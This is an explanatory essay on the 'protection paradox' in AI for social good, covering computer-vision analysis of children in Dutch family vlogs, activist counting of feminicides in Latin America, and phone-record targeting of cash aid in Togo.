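# The protection paradox in AI for social good

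## What the protection paradox claims

The protection paradox is the argument that collecting and analysing data about vulnerable people in order to protect them extends the surveillance and categorisation that first made them seem to need protection. Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) named the paradox in *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, which they presented that June at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

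The work began when a journalist asked Delfina Martinez Pandiani, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, to analyse one year of videos from a highly successful Dutch family vlog. Family vlogs are YouTube channels on which parents film their household's daily life and earn money from the audience. The journalist wanted figures on how often the children appear on screen, as evidence of possible labour exploitation; which emotions they display, as evidence of psychological exposure; and how often scenes include partial nudity, as evidence that the footage could attract sexual attention. The figures would support a push for stricter regulation. Given the amount of footage, the job seemed to call for computer vision, software that finds and classifies things in images, here faces, expressions and bare skin.

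Martinez Pandiani found the request tempting but was unsure whether to fulfil it. To show that strangers see too much of these children, a researcher would have to use software to analyse footage of the same children frame by frame and store the resulting inferences about them.

### Good causes and their critics

"AI for social good", or AI4SG, is the usual name for projects that apply AI to a public or humanitarian aim. *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the design and use of AI to prevent, reduce or solve problems that harm human life or the natural world, or to make socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments possible. The paper reviews 27 projects, including software that plans patrols against poachers and software that picks which homeless young people should receive HIV education so that they pass it on to others.

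Floridi and colleagues drew seven factors from these for designers to consider. Designers should test a system in small steps before releasing it widely, and guard against people gaming its inputs. They should let users ignore or change its interventions, and explain its outputs and purpose to the people who receive them. They should respect the consent given for the data, remove personal traits that are irrelevant to the outcome, and leave people free to decide for themselves what things mean. Floridi and colleagues say that careful thought about each factor is necessary but that all seven together are not sufficient, and they warn against using them as a checklist. They also observe that many such projects make citizens "visible" to institutions that could not see them before. They worry that biased systems may then treat these people unfairly. They discuss privacy separately, largely as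 a matter of consent. The protection paradox joins the two topics, because on that view the new visibility is already part of the harm.

Other critics object to the word "good". Moore (2019), in *AI for Not Bad*, argues that practitioners mostly define social good by domain, so a project counts as good because it concerns health, poverty or the climate. By that standard, a system for predicting crime qualifies even if it strengthens oppressive policing. So does the UN World Food Programme's partnership with the data company Palantir, which drew an outcry from campaigners for responsible data use. Moore proposes the more modest label "AI for not bad", and argues that anyone who wants to call a project good should commit to a definition of good and show that the project still meets it after subtracting its side effects: energy use, badly paid data labelling, and datafication, which is the turning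 of people's lives, bodies or behaviour into records that a computer can process.

In *'AI for Social Good,' is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet similarly criticize definitions of AI for social good as broad, aspirational and hollow. Their main example is the automation of welfare. Governments present it as a service to citizens, but in practice it increases surveillance of people who can't refuse consent because they need the benefits.

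A project with a clear aim and honest accounts could satisfy most of these critics. The protection paradox is harder to escape because it concerns the method, so even a project with an admirable aim can run into it. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues derive the paradox from the idea that vulnerability is openness to harm, which everyone has and which circumstances and institutions make worse for some. A small child is already easy to hurt, for example, and an arrangement in which the parents earn more when more strangers watch adds to the danger. A research project can also add to people's vulnerability. The "vulnerabilizing" practices of the paper's title are ways of handling data that make the people it describes easier to harm.

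Martinez Pandiani and colleagues limit their case to "platformized" lives, meaning lives that someone has made public and turned into a source of income on online platforms.

### The argument in four steps

The 2026 paper sets out the argument in continuous prose. Reconstructed as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions act on a harm only once someone has shown it to them as data.
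2. Producing that data means capturing and classifying the people concerned.
3. This capture is of the same kind as the capture that made those people need protection.
4. So the protection extends the harm.

This numbered version is a reconstruction, and it is stiffer than the original. Its advantage is that each line can fail separately.

The opening premise rests on the philosopher Judith Butler's point that a vulnerability has to be recognised before anyone responds to it. The paper adds that recognition now tends to depend on data. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues hold that testimony about harm should in many cases be enough to justify a restriction, though they claim that regulators often want data anyway. This premise is weaker than saying that harm is recognised only through data, but it still supports the argument wherever a regulator insists on numbers.

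The premise about capture is close to a truism for computer vision, because somebody has to find the children in the footage, represent them in machine-readable form and label them. But the amount of capture varies. Software that reports whether any child is in the picture captures much less about a family than software that recognises each sibling and follows each one from video to video.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the new capture is of the same kind as the old. This is somewhat plausible, because in both cases adults use a child's image for purposes the child did not choose. But a family vlog broadcasts a child's tantrum to strangers and sells advertising next to it, while a research team that counts faces on its own server and then deletes the footage does neither. Whether the two are the same kind of capture depends on what exactly the harm was, and "surveillance,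 extraction and categorisation" is too broad to identify it, since the phrase could also describe a school register.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Extends the harm" might mean that protection adds some harm of the type it was meant to reduce, or that it leaves people worse off overall. The premises support at most the first, milder reading, since they don't address how much harm protection adds or prevents. The paper's wording mostly fits that reading, as in the claim that protective efforts "can inadvertently" impose new exposure. The word "paradox" is therefore a little strong, because a measure can cause some of the harm it prevents without contradiction, as when a controlled burn destroys some forest to save the rest.

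The evidence for these claims is a conceptual analysis of one case. The team deliberately halted its software pipeline before running the analysis, and the paper contains no error rates and no measured effects on any child. The paper can show how protection might add to harm, but not how often this happens or how much harm results.

### The paradox of exposure

A close precursor of the protection paradox is the "paradox of exposure" that D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) describe in *Data Feminism*, a book about power in data science. In this paradox, the people who gain most when an institution counts them are also the people most endangered by being counted. Their example is undocumented immigrants and the United States census. The census determines how many seats each state holds in the House of Representatives and guides the distribution of federal money, so a community that it misses loses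 both representation and funding. But undocumented immigrants who fill in the form tell a government that can deport them where they live.

The example was topical because the census was then in dispute. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every respondent about citizenship. Civil rights advocates, state officials and professional statisticians protested that the question would probably cause large undercounts of Latino residents, immigrants and their relatives, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*. The Supreme Court blocked the question in June 2019, but a little over a year later the Trump administration planned to leave some immigrants out of the count. Some immigrants therefore had reason to fear both being counted and being left out.

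Staying out of sight is also risky. The law review article *The Surveillance Gap* describes undocumented immigrants, day labourers, homeless people and people with felony convictions as groups that miss out on services and legal protections because they are outside the ordinary flows of data. The welfare claimants whom Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet describe have the opposite problem, because they must give up their data to eat. Poor people can suffer from the state's attention and from the lack of it, and sometimes the same household suffers from both.

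Martinez Pandiani and colleagues present their own case as an instance of the paradox of exposure, which they describe broadly as systems that surface harm and also reproduce the conditions behind it. This description is wider than the original idea, which is worth distinguishing from the protection paradox. In the census case, an uncounted immigrant loses representation and funding, while a counted one risks deportation. These are different harms, whereas the protection paradox concerns a single type of harm, capture, which occurs both in the original problem and in the system meant to address it. Immigrants can also decide, at some risk, whether to fill in the census form, but the children in a family vlog did not choose to appear in either the videos or the dataset.

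The paper's main addition to data feminism concerns data that already exist. Data feminism developed around missing data, such as killings of women that no official body counts, and one of its remedies is for activists to collect the data themselves. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) still calls for collecting missing data about underrepresented people, although it adds consent as a possible new principle. On a video platform, however, billions of data points are already public, and the children are, if anything, too visible. The ethical question therefore shifts from whether to collect data to what researchers do with existing data.

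This argument rules out an easy answer, since a researcher who declines to gather data leaves every video online and every advertisement running. It also invites the objection that the people in the videos are already exposed to the channel's audience, so one more viewer, even a machine, hardly matters. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues reply that analysis creates labels, scores, archives of faces and published findings that did not exist before, some of which can outlast the channel. The reply is sound, but it makes the size of the harm depend on what a particular project creates and keeps, so the paradox has little force against a project that creates little and keeps nothing.

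### Whether it is only a trade-off

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still see no paradox. Uncovering abuse nearly always requires some loss of privacy. A doctor who suspects that a child has been beaten examines the child, and a labour inspector reads the payroll. We accept these intrusions only when the accountability they make possible justifies them. On this view, the journalist's request involves a familiar trade-off between privacy and accountability, and calling it a paradox makes an ordinary decision look impossible.

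Martinez Pandiani and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that treating the problem as a trade-off ignores who is acting. In their account, people with technical and institutional power claim the authority to intervene on behalf of those they depict as vulnerable, and the intervention extends the same extraction and categorisation that seemed to make it necessary.

The point about authority is a good one. A patient who agrees to a scan gives up some privacy, but also makes the decision and gets the diagnosis. In the family vlog case, a journalist proposes the project, a data scientist and an ethics board decide whether to do it, a regulator may or may not act, and the children lose privacy. Comparing only the privacy lost with the accountability gained would make the two cases look the same. It would also hide the researchers' conflict of interest, since they gain publications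 and grants from the same footage that earns the parents advertising money.

Still, the reply shows only that the wrong people may be making the trade-off, not that there is no trade-off to make. If the children could decide, they or someone they trusted would still have to ask whether the intrusion was worth it. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues also weigh costs and benefits themselves. They insist that their reflective questions "cannot be translated into a numerical trade-off", but in discussing European data protection law they endorse a test under which a project must not cause disproportionate disadvantage and must strike a fair balance between the interests involved. They allow that the balance may come out against a project, or against one technology within it. So they accept that weighing is unavoidable but hold that it cannot be done by arithmetic alone. That is reasonable, but it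 concedes a good deal to the sceptic. The remaining disagreement is over who has the authority to decide and whether the cost and the benefit are of one kind.

### Reform that backfires

Another reason for caution is the form of the argument. "The attempt to help makes things worse" is among the oldest objections to reform. In the lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) sorted the standard objections into three theses: a reform produces the opposite of what it aims at (perversity), changes nothing that matters (futility), or endangers some earlier achievement (jeopardy). The lecture grew into the 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*.

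Hirschman traced the perversity thesis from opponents of the French Revolution to critics of the modern welfare state, and found much the same argument each time. Critics of the English Poor Laws held that relief created poverty by rewarding idleness. A century and a half later, the American writer Charles Murray argued in *Losing Ground* that welfare had increased the number of poor people. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects do occur, but not "to anything like the extent that is claimed". He thought the idea attracts people, whether or not it is true, because it is simple and startling and lets the analyst feel cleverer than the reformer.

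Hirschman's example of Colombia's 1936 land reform, Law 200, bears directly on protective measures. He became certain that people had "unjustly defamed" the law, which had a number of useful results. It was intended to turn tenants into owners, but by most local accounts it did the reverse, because landowners evicted their tenants before it could help them. Hirschman went through the historical record after growing suspicious of how automatically people repeated this story. In his view, side effects more often reduce a benefit without eliminating it. Seat belts, for example, may cause some crashes by making some drivers careless, but they are still very unlikely to raise total deaths.

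Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, reaches a similar conclusion about more recent debates. Evidence sometimes supports the three theses, but they are often "evidence-free speculations", and both the left and the right use them.

Hirschman was not writing about data, and Martinez Pandiani and colleagues do not cite him, but it is fair to apply his warning to the protection paradox. The stronger reading of the paradox, that protection leaves people worse off, is a perversity thesis, so it needs evidence that the harm grew in the particular case. The sceptic's trade-off is the more moderate objection that a reform sacrifices too much, which Hirschman distinguishes from perversity.

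The 2026 paper is not reactionary, since Martinez Pandiani and colleagues offer a protocol for doing AI4SG research more carefully rather than dismissing it wholesale. Hirschman expected perverse effects to be rare partly because policymakers act repeatedly, notice what went wrong and correct it. This reasoning fits data projects badly because it works when the people affected can complain. A four-year-old whose data is in a dataset will not complain to an ethics board, and nobody can recall a finding once it is published.

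### Three tests

The weak points of the argument suggest three questions to put to any case of data-driven protection:

- *Necessity*: could the project reach its aim with less personal data?
- *Sameness*: does the new capture do the same damage as the old?
- *Balance*: does the added harm exceed the harm that the project prevents?

European data protection law, as Martinez Pandiani and colleagues read it, requires researchers to ask whether the technology is necessary to a legitimate goal and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Such an alternative often does exist. Floridi and colleagues describe a team that wanted to track whether hospital staff clean their hands. Ordinary video would have worked well, but it would also have recorded everybody on the ward. The team instead used depth images, which capture the shapes of bodies but not identifying details. They lost some useful visual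 detail, but their system still outperformed the existing ones.

The alternative need not be software. Moore holds that a project should do at least as well as other interventions that use similar resources. Suppose the journalist wants to show what share of a channel's running time has a child on screen. A person could check about 385 moments picked at random from the year's footage and count those that show a child. That is enough for a sampling error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, however long the footage is, by the usual formula (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²). The research team planned to check 5,000 frames by hand just to test how well its child detector performed. For a claim about one channel, or even the four that the team settled on, the detector seems unnecessary. A regulator that wanted to monitor thousands of channels every month would have more reason to use one.

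The question of sameness relies on the contested premise, and answering it requires a precise description of the original harm. In family vlogs, the harm includes exposure to strangers, income that depends on that exposure, and sexual attention. Publishing a total for each channel without naming the channel does hardly any of this damage. Publishing a file of the times at which partly undressed children appear would do all of it and make the footage easier for predators to find. The same research group could produce both outputs with the same good intentions. If a project causes a different type of harm, as with deportation in the census case, it may be indefensible, but not because of the protection paradox.

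Balance is the hardest to settle because the benefit is uncertain. The software harms the children in the dataset as soon as it runs. The benefit arrives only if a regulator reads the figures, acts on them and enforces the result, and then it goes largely to children who are filmed later. Refusing to use data can also do harm. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, phone companies' call records might have let epidemiologists follow the spread of the disease, but concern for users' privacy and the commercial value of the records held up their release. Floridi and colleagues call this a complex ethical dilemma, and anyone who thinks the delay was right has to count the infections that faster tracking might have prevented. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues are right that there is no way to convert a child's embarrassment into an equivalent amount of regulation. But much of what matters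 to the balance can be counted, including how many people a system screens, how often it is wrong about them, and how many of them it helps.

A project that fails on necessity is bad practice whether or not there is a paradox. The protection paradox holds in its strong form only where the new capture causes the same kind of harm as the old and causes more of it than the project prevents. If the new capture causes less of that harm than the project prevents, the people being protected give up some of what they were already losing in exchange for safety, and they might well agree to that if asked.

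## Why harm has to become data before institutions act

The protection paradox starts from the premise that institutions act on a harm only once someone has shown it to them as data. This premise rests on an older claim about attention, which Judith Butler makes in *Precarious Life* (2004), a book of essays written after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Butler asks why Americans mourned some deaths in public and ignored others. Newspapers ran obituaries for people who died in the attacks, but not for the people American forces killed in the wars that followed. Butler concludes that vulnerability alone does not move people to help. They must first perceive and recognise it, with "no guarantee that this will happen", and whether they do depends on their existing norms about whose suffering matters.

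Butler's claim concerns norms, and a neighbour who hears a child scream can recognise harm without any data. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues add the claim that harm has to become data before institutions act. They offer this as an observation about AI for social good and European regulation, and don't try to measure how often it is true. They think testimony should often be enough, but they produce data anyway because regulators find a demand for accountability harder to dismiss when it arrives in a form they are used to handling.

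The premise covers several uses of data. A total can show that a problem exists or how large it is, and it can embarrass an institution that knows about the problem and has done nothing. Institutions can use individual records to decide whom to help. The difference matters for privacy because a published total need not identify anybody, whereas an aid agency has to know whom to pay.

### Counting feminicide

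The case for producing data is strongest where officials have failed to collect any. Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Latin American activists and scholars introduced the term (*feminicidio* in Spanish) alongside the older "femicide" to include the state's part in the violence, whether through omission, negligence or complicity.

Official records often fail to identify femicides. According to United Nations figures in *Understudied and underaddressed*, records of four in ten killings of women lack the details that would show whether they were femicides, such as the relationship between killer and victim. *Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap to several causes. Some countries have no law on feminicide and so collect no data on it. Elsewhere, officials often file the deaths as ordinary homicides without noting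 the circumstances, and demoralised families are reluctant to report violence. A Northeastern University policy brief (2026) notes that governments of countries with high rates of feminicide also have a motive to undercount, since full figures invite criticism at home and abroad.

Unless each death and its circumstances are recorded, nobody can show how many victims had already asked the police for help, or make the case for a shelter in a town where several women have died.

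Argentina had no official count of femicides in 2008, when Ada Beatriz Rico and two colleagues at La Casa del Encuentro, a feminist association in Buenos Aires, decided to start one. According to Global Press Journal, Rico went through 40 media sources a day by herself. The association's database includes each victim's name, age and location, the weapon, her relationship to the killer, her children and any earlier complaints. The first report, published that November, was incomplete. The family of Adriana Marisel Zambrano, whose ex-partner had killed her some months before, asked Rico to add her name. The association reissued the report in early 2009 and has published one every year since.

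Many other groups do similar work. D'Ignazio and her co-authors call the result "counterdata", data that people outside powerful institutions produce to fill gaps in the official record and challenge it. Their wider project has catalogued more than 150 such efforts, and for the 2022 article they interviewed 15 people from ten of them. Seven of the ten rely mainly on news reports. Two others, which track missing and murdered Indigenous women and police killings of Black women, depend more on families, court records and public information requests, because press coverage of these cases is poor.

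Searching the news is slow. A query such as "woman killed" returns too many irrelevant stories, so activists search for the phrases journalists use, including demeaning ones. Helena Suárez Val, who runs the Uruguayan count, searches for terms including "lifeless", "prostitute" and "man dressed as a woman", the last because newspapers often misgender murdered trans women. Activists follow each case over time, since first reports often contain mistakes and a woman listed as injured may die later.

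Machine learning helps at the search stage. Classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories, pick out news stories that probably describe a feminicide. The software then groups articles about the same event and emails them to the activists each day. *Counting Feminicide* (D'Ignazio, 2024) includes a chapter on designing such tools with activists. D'Ignazio's team had considered a system that would find cases, verify them and enter them in the database automatically, but the activists refused, as she recalls in MIT News' *3 Questions*. They considered bearing witness to each death part of the work, despite the emotional burden. A person also has to judge each case because laws and activists define feminicide in different ways.

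The collaboration has since moved on to journalism. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) held workshops where activists and journalists labelled news stories about gender-related violence, a first step towards software that might help reporters cover it responsibly. They are still undecided on whether AI should have any role in that coverage.

### What the counts achieved

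La Casa del Encuentro kept Argentina's only national tally of femicides until 2015, the year of mass protests under the slogan *Ni una menos* ("not one woman less"). That year the government ordered that national statistics be collected and published, according to Femicide Watch's *Feminist activism and policy responses to gender-based violence in Latin America*, and the Supreme Court created a registry. Equal Measures 2030 (2024) also credits the protests with a longer maximum sentence for rape and a law that supports victims' children.

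It is hard to say how much of this the counting caused. Journalists treat the activists as authorities on feminicide, so their figures probably helped make separate crimes look like a national problem. But single deaths also prompted legislators to act. Ley Micaela, which requires every government employee to take training on gender-based violence, is named after Micaela García and was passed in response to her murder in 2017.

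The counts seem to have had less effect on the courts. Northeastern University's brief reports 278 feminicides in Argentina in 2018 and only 7 convictions, under 3%. Trials take years, so the share may have risen since, but the brief also reports that about 98% of cases of feminicide and violence against women in Latin America went unpunished in 2016. The official count also remains in dispute. Rico says her association finds 50 to 60 more femicides every year than the Supreme Court does.

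In Guatemala, the femicide rate has nearly halved since the government began collecting data in 2013, according to Global Press Journal. However, the country's overall murder rate also fell steeply in those years, so collecting data may have had little to do with the decline.

Feminicide counting does well on the test of necessity because nobody can count deaths without some record of each one. Most of the activists' records come from articles already in print, and the activists can limit what they publish themselves, for example by choosing how precisely a map shows where a woman died.

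The protection paradox barely applies here, because recording a killing in a spreadsheet does not repeat the harm. The victims' relatives are the people most exposed, and some of them ask for the killing to be recorded. The Sovereign Bodies Institute, which tracks violence against Indigenous people, spoke with a daughter who cried at the prospect of seeing her mother in its database. She explained that her mother had felt unimportant all her life, and that it meant everything that her mother would "finally count to someone".

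### Finding poor households in Togo

Aid programmes, by contrast, have to reach particular living people. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, more than half of Togo's roughly 8 million people lived below the international poverty line, and lockdowns stopped many of them from working. That April the government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), which paid people about $20 a month through mobile money, a service for holding and sending cash by phone.

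In its first phase, the programme paid about 510,000 people around the capital. Officials selected informal workers, such as street vendors and taxi drivers, using the occupations people gave when they registered to vote. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, in partnership with the charity GiveDirectly, but it had no register of household incomes. The last census was from 2011 and had no data on wealth. The budget would cover only 29% of the people who registered in the eligible areas.

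Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped to choose them:

1. They took public estimates of relative wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo, which one of them, Joshua Blumenstock, had helped to derive from satellite images. By averaging these, they ranked Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the programme focused on the poorest 100.
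2. In September 2020 the national statistics institute surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers who appeared to live in those cantons. The researchers used answers about assets and household members to estimate how much each person consumed per day. Economists call this kind of estimate a proxy means test.
3. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money. The records show who contacted whom, when and through which phone tower, but not what anyone said. The researchers turned them into several hundred measures for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts, the places where the person made calls and the balance in their mobile money account.
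4. They trained a model on the surveyed subscribers to predict the proxy means test from phone use. The predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the test, where 1 would be a perfect match.
5. They used the model to estimate the wealth of every subscriber on the network, and the programme paid the poorest-looking people among those who had registered from the eligible cantons.

Other governments could copy the method, since phone companies elsewhere keep much the same records, as *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) points out.

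To judge the method, the researchers simulated several ways of choosing 29% of people, both for the rural programme and for a hypothetical national one. They compared the exclusion error of each, which is the share of the poorest 29% it misses.

| Way of choosing recipients | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
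| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test from a full household register | no data | 37% |

The phone method beat every other option Togo had for the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. The proxy means test used to judge it is also a rough measure of poverty, capturing only about 48% of the variation in household consumption. Many of the wrongly chosen recipients were still poor. By that measure, 76% of the people in the phone survey were below the international poverty line, so the choice was largely between poor people and slightly less poor people.

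The researchers report 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than when recipients are chosen by area. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that range for the rural programme, but the 4% figure comes from the national simulation. In the rural programme, there were 13% fewer errors than when choosing by prefecture and 21% fewer than when choosing by canton.

### Who was scored and who was missing

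The phone records for March to September 2020 covered 5.83 million subscribers, and the plan that September was to pay 60,000 people, or about one for every 97 subscribers. A subscriber here means a phone number, and many Togolese have several. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that 49,083 registrations met the eligibility criteria, but also describes the programme as paying hundreds of thousands of people by August 2021. On either figure, most phone numbers in the records belonged to people who received nothing from the rural programme.

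Comparing the phone method with the next best methods gives a better measure of what the phone records added. If the simulated error rates held for 60,000 payments, the phone method would send about 28,200 to people among the poorest 29%, compared with 24,600 if farm workers came first and 23,400 if recipients were chosen by prefecture. Analysing 5.83 million phone histories would therefore send about 3,600 to 4,800 more payments to that group.

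The researchers' welfare calculation assumes a budget of about $4 million for 154,238 registrants. Paying only 29% of them would give each person about $89, or eleven weeks' consumption for someone living on $1.18 a day. Splitting the money equally among all registrants would need no poverty scores, but each person would get only $26. The researchers count a dollar as worth more to a poorer person, so they calculate that well-chosen targeting does more good than an equal split.

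People outside the phone system were worse off than those inside it. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone in the 2018–2019 national survey. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person per day, against $2.56 for those that gave one. The exclusion errors in the table don't count people outside the phone system. They would have missed out under the other methods too, because Novissi paid only by mobile money. Even owning a phone was not always enough, since 27% of the registrations in November and December 2020 came from SIM cards with no recent history to analyse.

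### Could Togo have used less data?

The government had a good reason to identify individuals. Officials knew that people were hungry, but not whom to pay first. They had too little money for everyone and no list of the poor, and building one during a pandemic would have taken too long. This is the clearest case for the claim that institutions need data before they can help.

Everyone's phone records may not have been necessary. The voter register already contained occupations, and a rule that put farm workers first would have come within six percentage points of the phone method in the rural programme and slightly beaten it nationally. A six-point gap matters when the people missed are among the poorest in the country, so a government could reasonably decide to use the phone records. But it should compare the phone method with the farm-worker rule, not with doing nothing.

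The programme could also have kept the phone method and analysed far fewer people. Applicants had to register by phone, so it could have asked for permission at that point and scored only those who agreed. Even if the model had scored all 485,977 SIM cards that eventually registered, it would have left out more than nine in ten phone numbers. Asking permission might have slowed the payments, and the researchers would still have needed some location data to find people for their survey. They got consent from survey participants before linking their answers to their phone records, but then applied the model to the whole network.

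The researchers also took precautions, replacing phone numbers with codes and keeping the files on secure university servers. But they acknowledge that outsiders can often identify some people in such files, and they suggest research into differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

The most accurate method in the table, a proxy means test, would have required a national register of what each household owns. People would at least know that they were answering questions, and those without phones could take part. The test's 37% error rate is a best case, however, because the researchers built and tested it on the same survey, and such tests lose accuracy as they age. J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer* concludes that phone data should not replace traditional methods where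 a government has the time and information to use them. In 2022 Togo was planning a household register, which weakens the case for using phone records in the next emergency.

The phone method also becomes less accurate over time. Precision, the share of payments that go to the intended group, fell by 10% to 14% when the model and phone records were about 18 months old. That would erase most of the method's advantage over choosing by area. To keep the advantage, a government would have to repeat the survey and obtain everyone's phone records again.

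Later research also found limits to what phone records can show. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) used a randomised trial of the programme to test whether phone data could reveal the effects of the cash. Surveys showed that recipients had better food security and mental health and felt better off. Estimates based on phone data did not show similar effects, although related methods had predicted who was poor. The published version (2025) reports that the two agree once researchers add outcome data collected after the payments, so researchers still had to go back and ask people to learn whether the money had helped.

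### When institutions already know

Some institutions have all the information they need and still do not act. Global Press Journal reports that courts in Puerto Rico deny more than half of requests for domestic violence protection orders. A woman who applies has given the authorities her name and an account of what happened to her. Some denials may be justified, but a judge who doubts her account needs evidence about her case, which a national dataset cannot supply. *Strategies to overcome barriers to the statistical representation of femicide data* calls documentation an essential first step in recognising femicide, but adds that data systems will last only with political will and funding.

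When an institution knows about a harm and does nothing, campaigners use data to pressure it. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues have this situation in mind when they defend producing evidence for regulators. Argentina's experience partly supports them, since activists there spent years counting cases before the official registry existed. But if campaigners always respond to inaction with more data, officials can delay by asking for better data, and the people described in it lose privacy each time. Refusing to provide more data also harms whoever needs help in the meantime.

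Asking an institution which figure would change its decision is one way to find out what the data are for. Togo's government could have answered precisely, because it needed a ranked list of registrants before it could send money. A regulator that is unsure how common a problem is needs only a rough total. If an official cannot name a figure that would matter, collecting more personal data is hard to justify.

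The request to analyse a Dutch family vlog is closer to the protection-order case than to Togo's. Anyone online can see that the children are on camera and that advertisements run beside them, so officials could already decide whether parents should be allowed to earn money this way. Figures might help persuade them, and a rule limiting children's hours on screen would need some measure of time, but neither decision requires a record of each child's emotions.

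## How building a dataset adds exposure: children in family videos

Measuring how long the children in a family vlog spend on screen requires turning a year of family life into a dataset. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call the resulting harm "exposure". A video that most viewers would soon have forgotten gains a "secondary life" as a research record, which may reach officials, employers or strangers who would never have watched the video. The paper is about the team's own unfinished project, so it can explain choice by choice how this can happen.

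### The planned pipeline

The paper discusses the risks of all three measures the journalist wanted (screen time, emotions and partial nudity), but it gives a full set of technical decisions only for screen time.

The journalist wanted to study one family. The ethics board encouraged a broader sample, because studying one household concentrates scrutiny on a few identifiable children. Including every family vlog in the Netherlands would have spread the scrutiny, but the software would have analyzed far more children. The team settled on four channels.

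The study selected channels with high engagement on the grounds that a regulator needs to see the content that platforms promote and pay for, which a random sample might miss. This draws more attention to the children who already get the most. Four very popular channels also cannot represent Dutch family vlogging in general. Using four channels instead of one makes it harder to link a result to one family, but it adds three families to the dataset without supporting a much broader claim.

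The team then chose to analyse frames, the individual pictures that make up a video. Thumbnails, the still images that advertise each video, would have been the least intrusive material, but they can't show how long a child is on screen. The team also considered tracking each child separately, which could reveal that one sibling appears much more than another. That would have required storing a collection of the children's faces. The team decided that a claim about child labour did not justify this, so the software would report only whether any child was present.

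It would work in five steps:

1. A detector looks for people in each frame and accepts a detection only if its confidence is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A second model, trained on pictures of faces, labels each person "minor" or "adult", whichever it rates as more probable.
3. The frame counts as showing a child if the second model labels anyone in it a minor.
4. The team adds up the frames for each video and channel, and keeps track of the type of content.
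5. People check 5,000 frames by hand to find out how well the software handles this footage.

The second step is poorly suited to its purpose. According to the paper, a child looking away from the camera may still count as present for a labour claim, but a model trained on faces gets little information from the back of a toddler's head. The manual check should show how often this causes mistakes.

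The team planned to run everything on local servers, so no footage would go to a cloud company. It would delete the data as soon as it had its results and publish only totals for each channel, without channel names or screenshots. The team paused the work before running the models, so there are no results.

Leaving out the names may not hide the families for long. Anyone can look up which Dutch family channels are most popular, and the journalist already knows one of the four. The deletion rule also has a gap, since a project that stops before it has results never has to delete anything. Setting a calendar date for deletion would fix this.

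### Counting the judgments

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues worry about "inferential density", the number of separate machine judgments made about one person. They give no video lengths or frame rates, so any figure depends on assumptions. Suppose that each channel posts one 15-minute video a day and that the software examines one frame per second:

15 × 60 × 365 = 328,500 frames per channel per year

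Four channels would produce about 1.3 million frames. Applying the journalist's three measures to every frame would take about 3.9 million judgments. The same videos would have 1,460 thumbnails.

A child visible in half of one channel's frames would be judged about 164,000 times per measure, or roughly 490,000 times for all three. Asking only whether any child is present does not greatly reduce this number, because the software still has to classify each person in the frame. It does let the team keep less information afterwards.

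The number of judgments alone is a poor measure of harm. Software that keeps only a running total reduces 328,500 judgments to one percentage. If it instead saves a line of data for each second, it creates a log of when a child was in the room. With the other two measures added, the log would also show when the software labeled her as sad or partly undressed. High inferential density makes such a log possible, but the log harms the child mainly if someone keeps it or acts on it.

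The paper advises researchers to use the least intrusive level of detail that can support their claim, for instance by trying thumbnails before frames. The team had a good reason to reject thumbnails, but that did not mean the software had to examine the whole year.

### Checking a sample by hand

About 385 random moments are enough to estimate the share of a channel's running time that shows a child to within five percentage points. A regulator might want a narrower margin. The 2026 paper does not do this calculation, but the same standard formula gives the number of frames, *n*, that someone would need to check:

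*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

Here *p* is the true share, *E* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Since nobody knows *p* in advance, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of two percentage points:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,401

A person who spent five seconds on each frame would finish in less than three and a half hours.

The planned 5,000-frame check could therefore be nearly enough to answer the question. If the team drew those frames at random from all four channels, the margin of error for the combined total would be about 1.4 percentage points. With 1,250 frames from each channel, the margin for a single channel would be about 2.8 points.

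The detector would still add some precision, because the team could use the manual check to correct the software's total. If people and software agreed on nine frames in ten, the combined margin would shrink from 1.4 points to about 0.9. Analysing 1.3 million frames would therefore narrow the margin by only half a percentage point, which seems unlikely to matter to any law.

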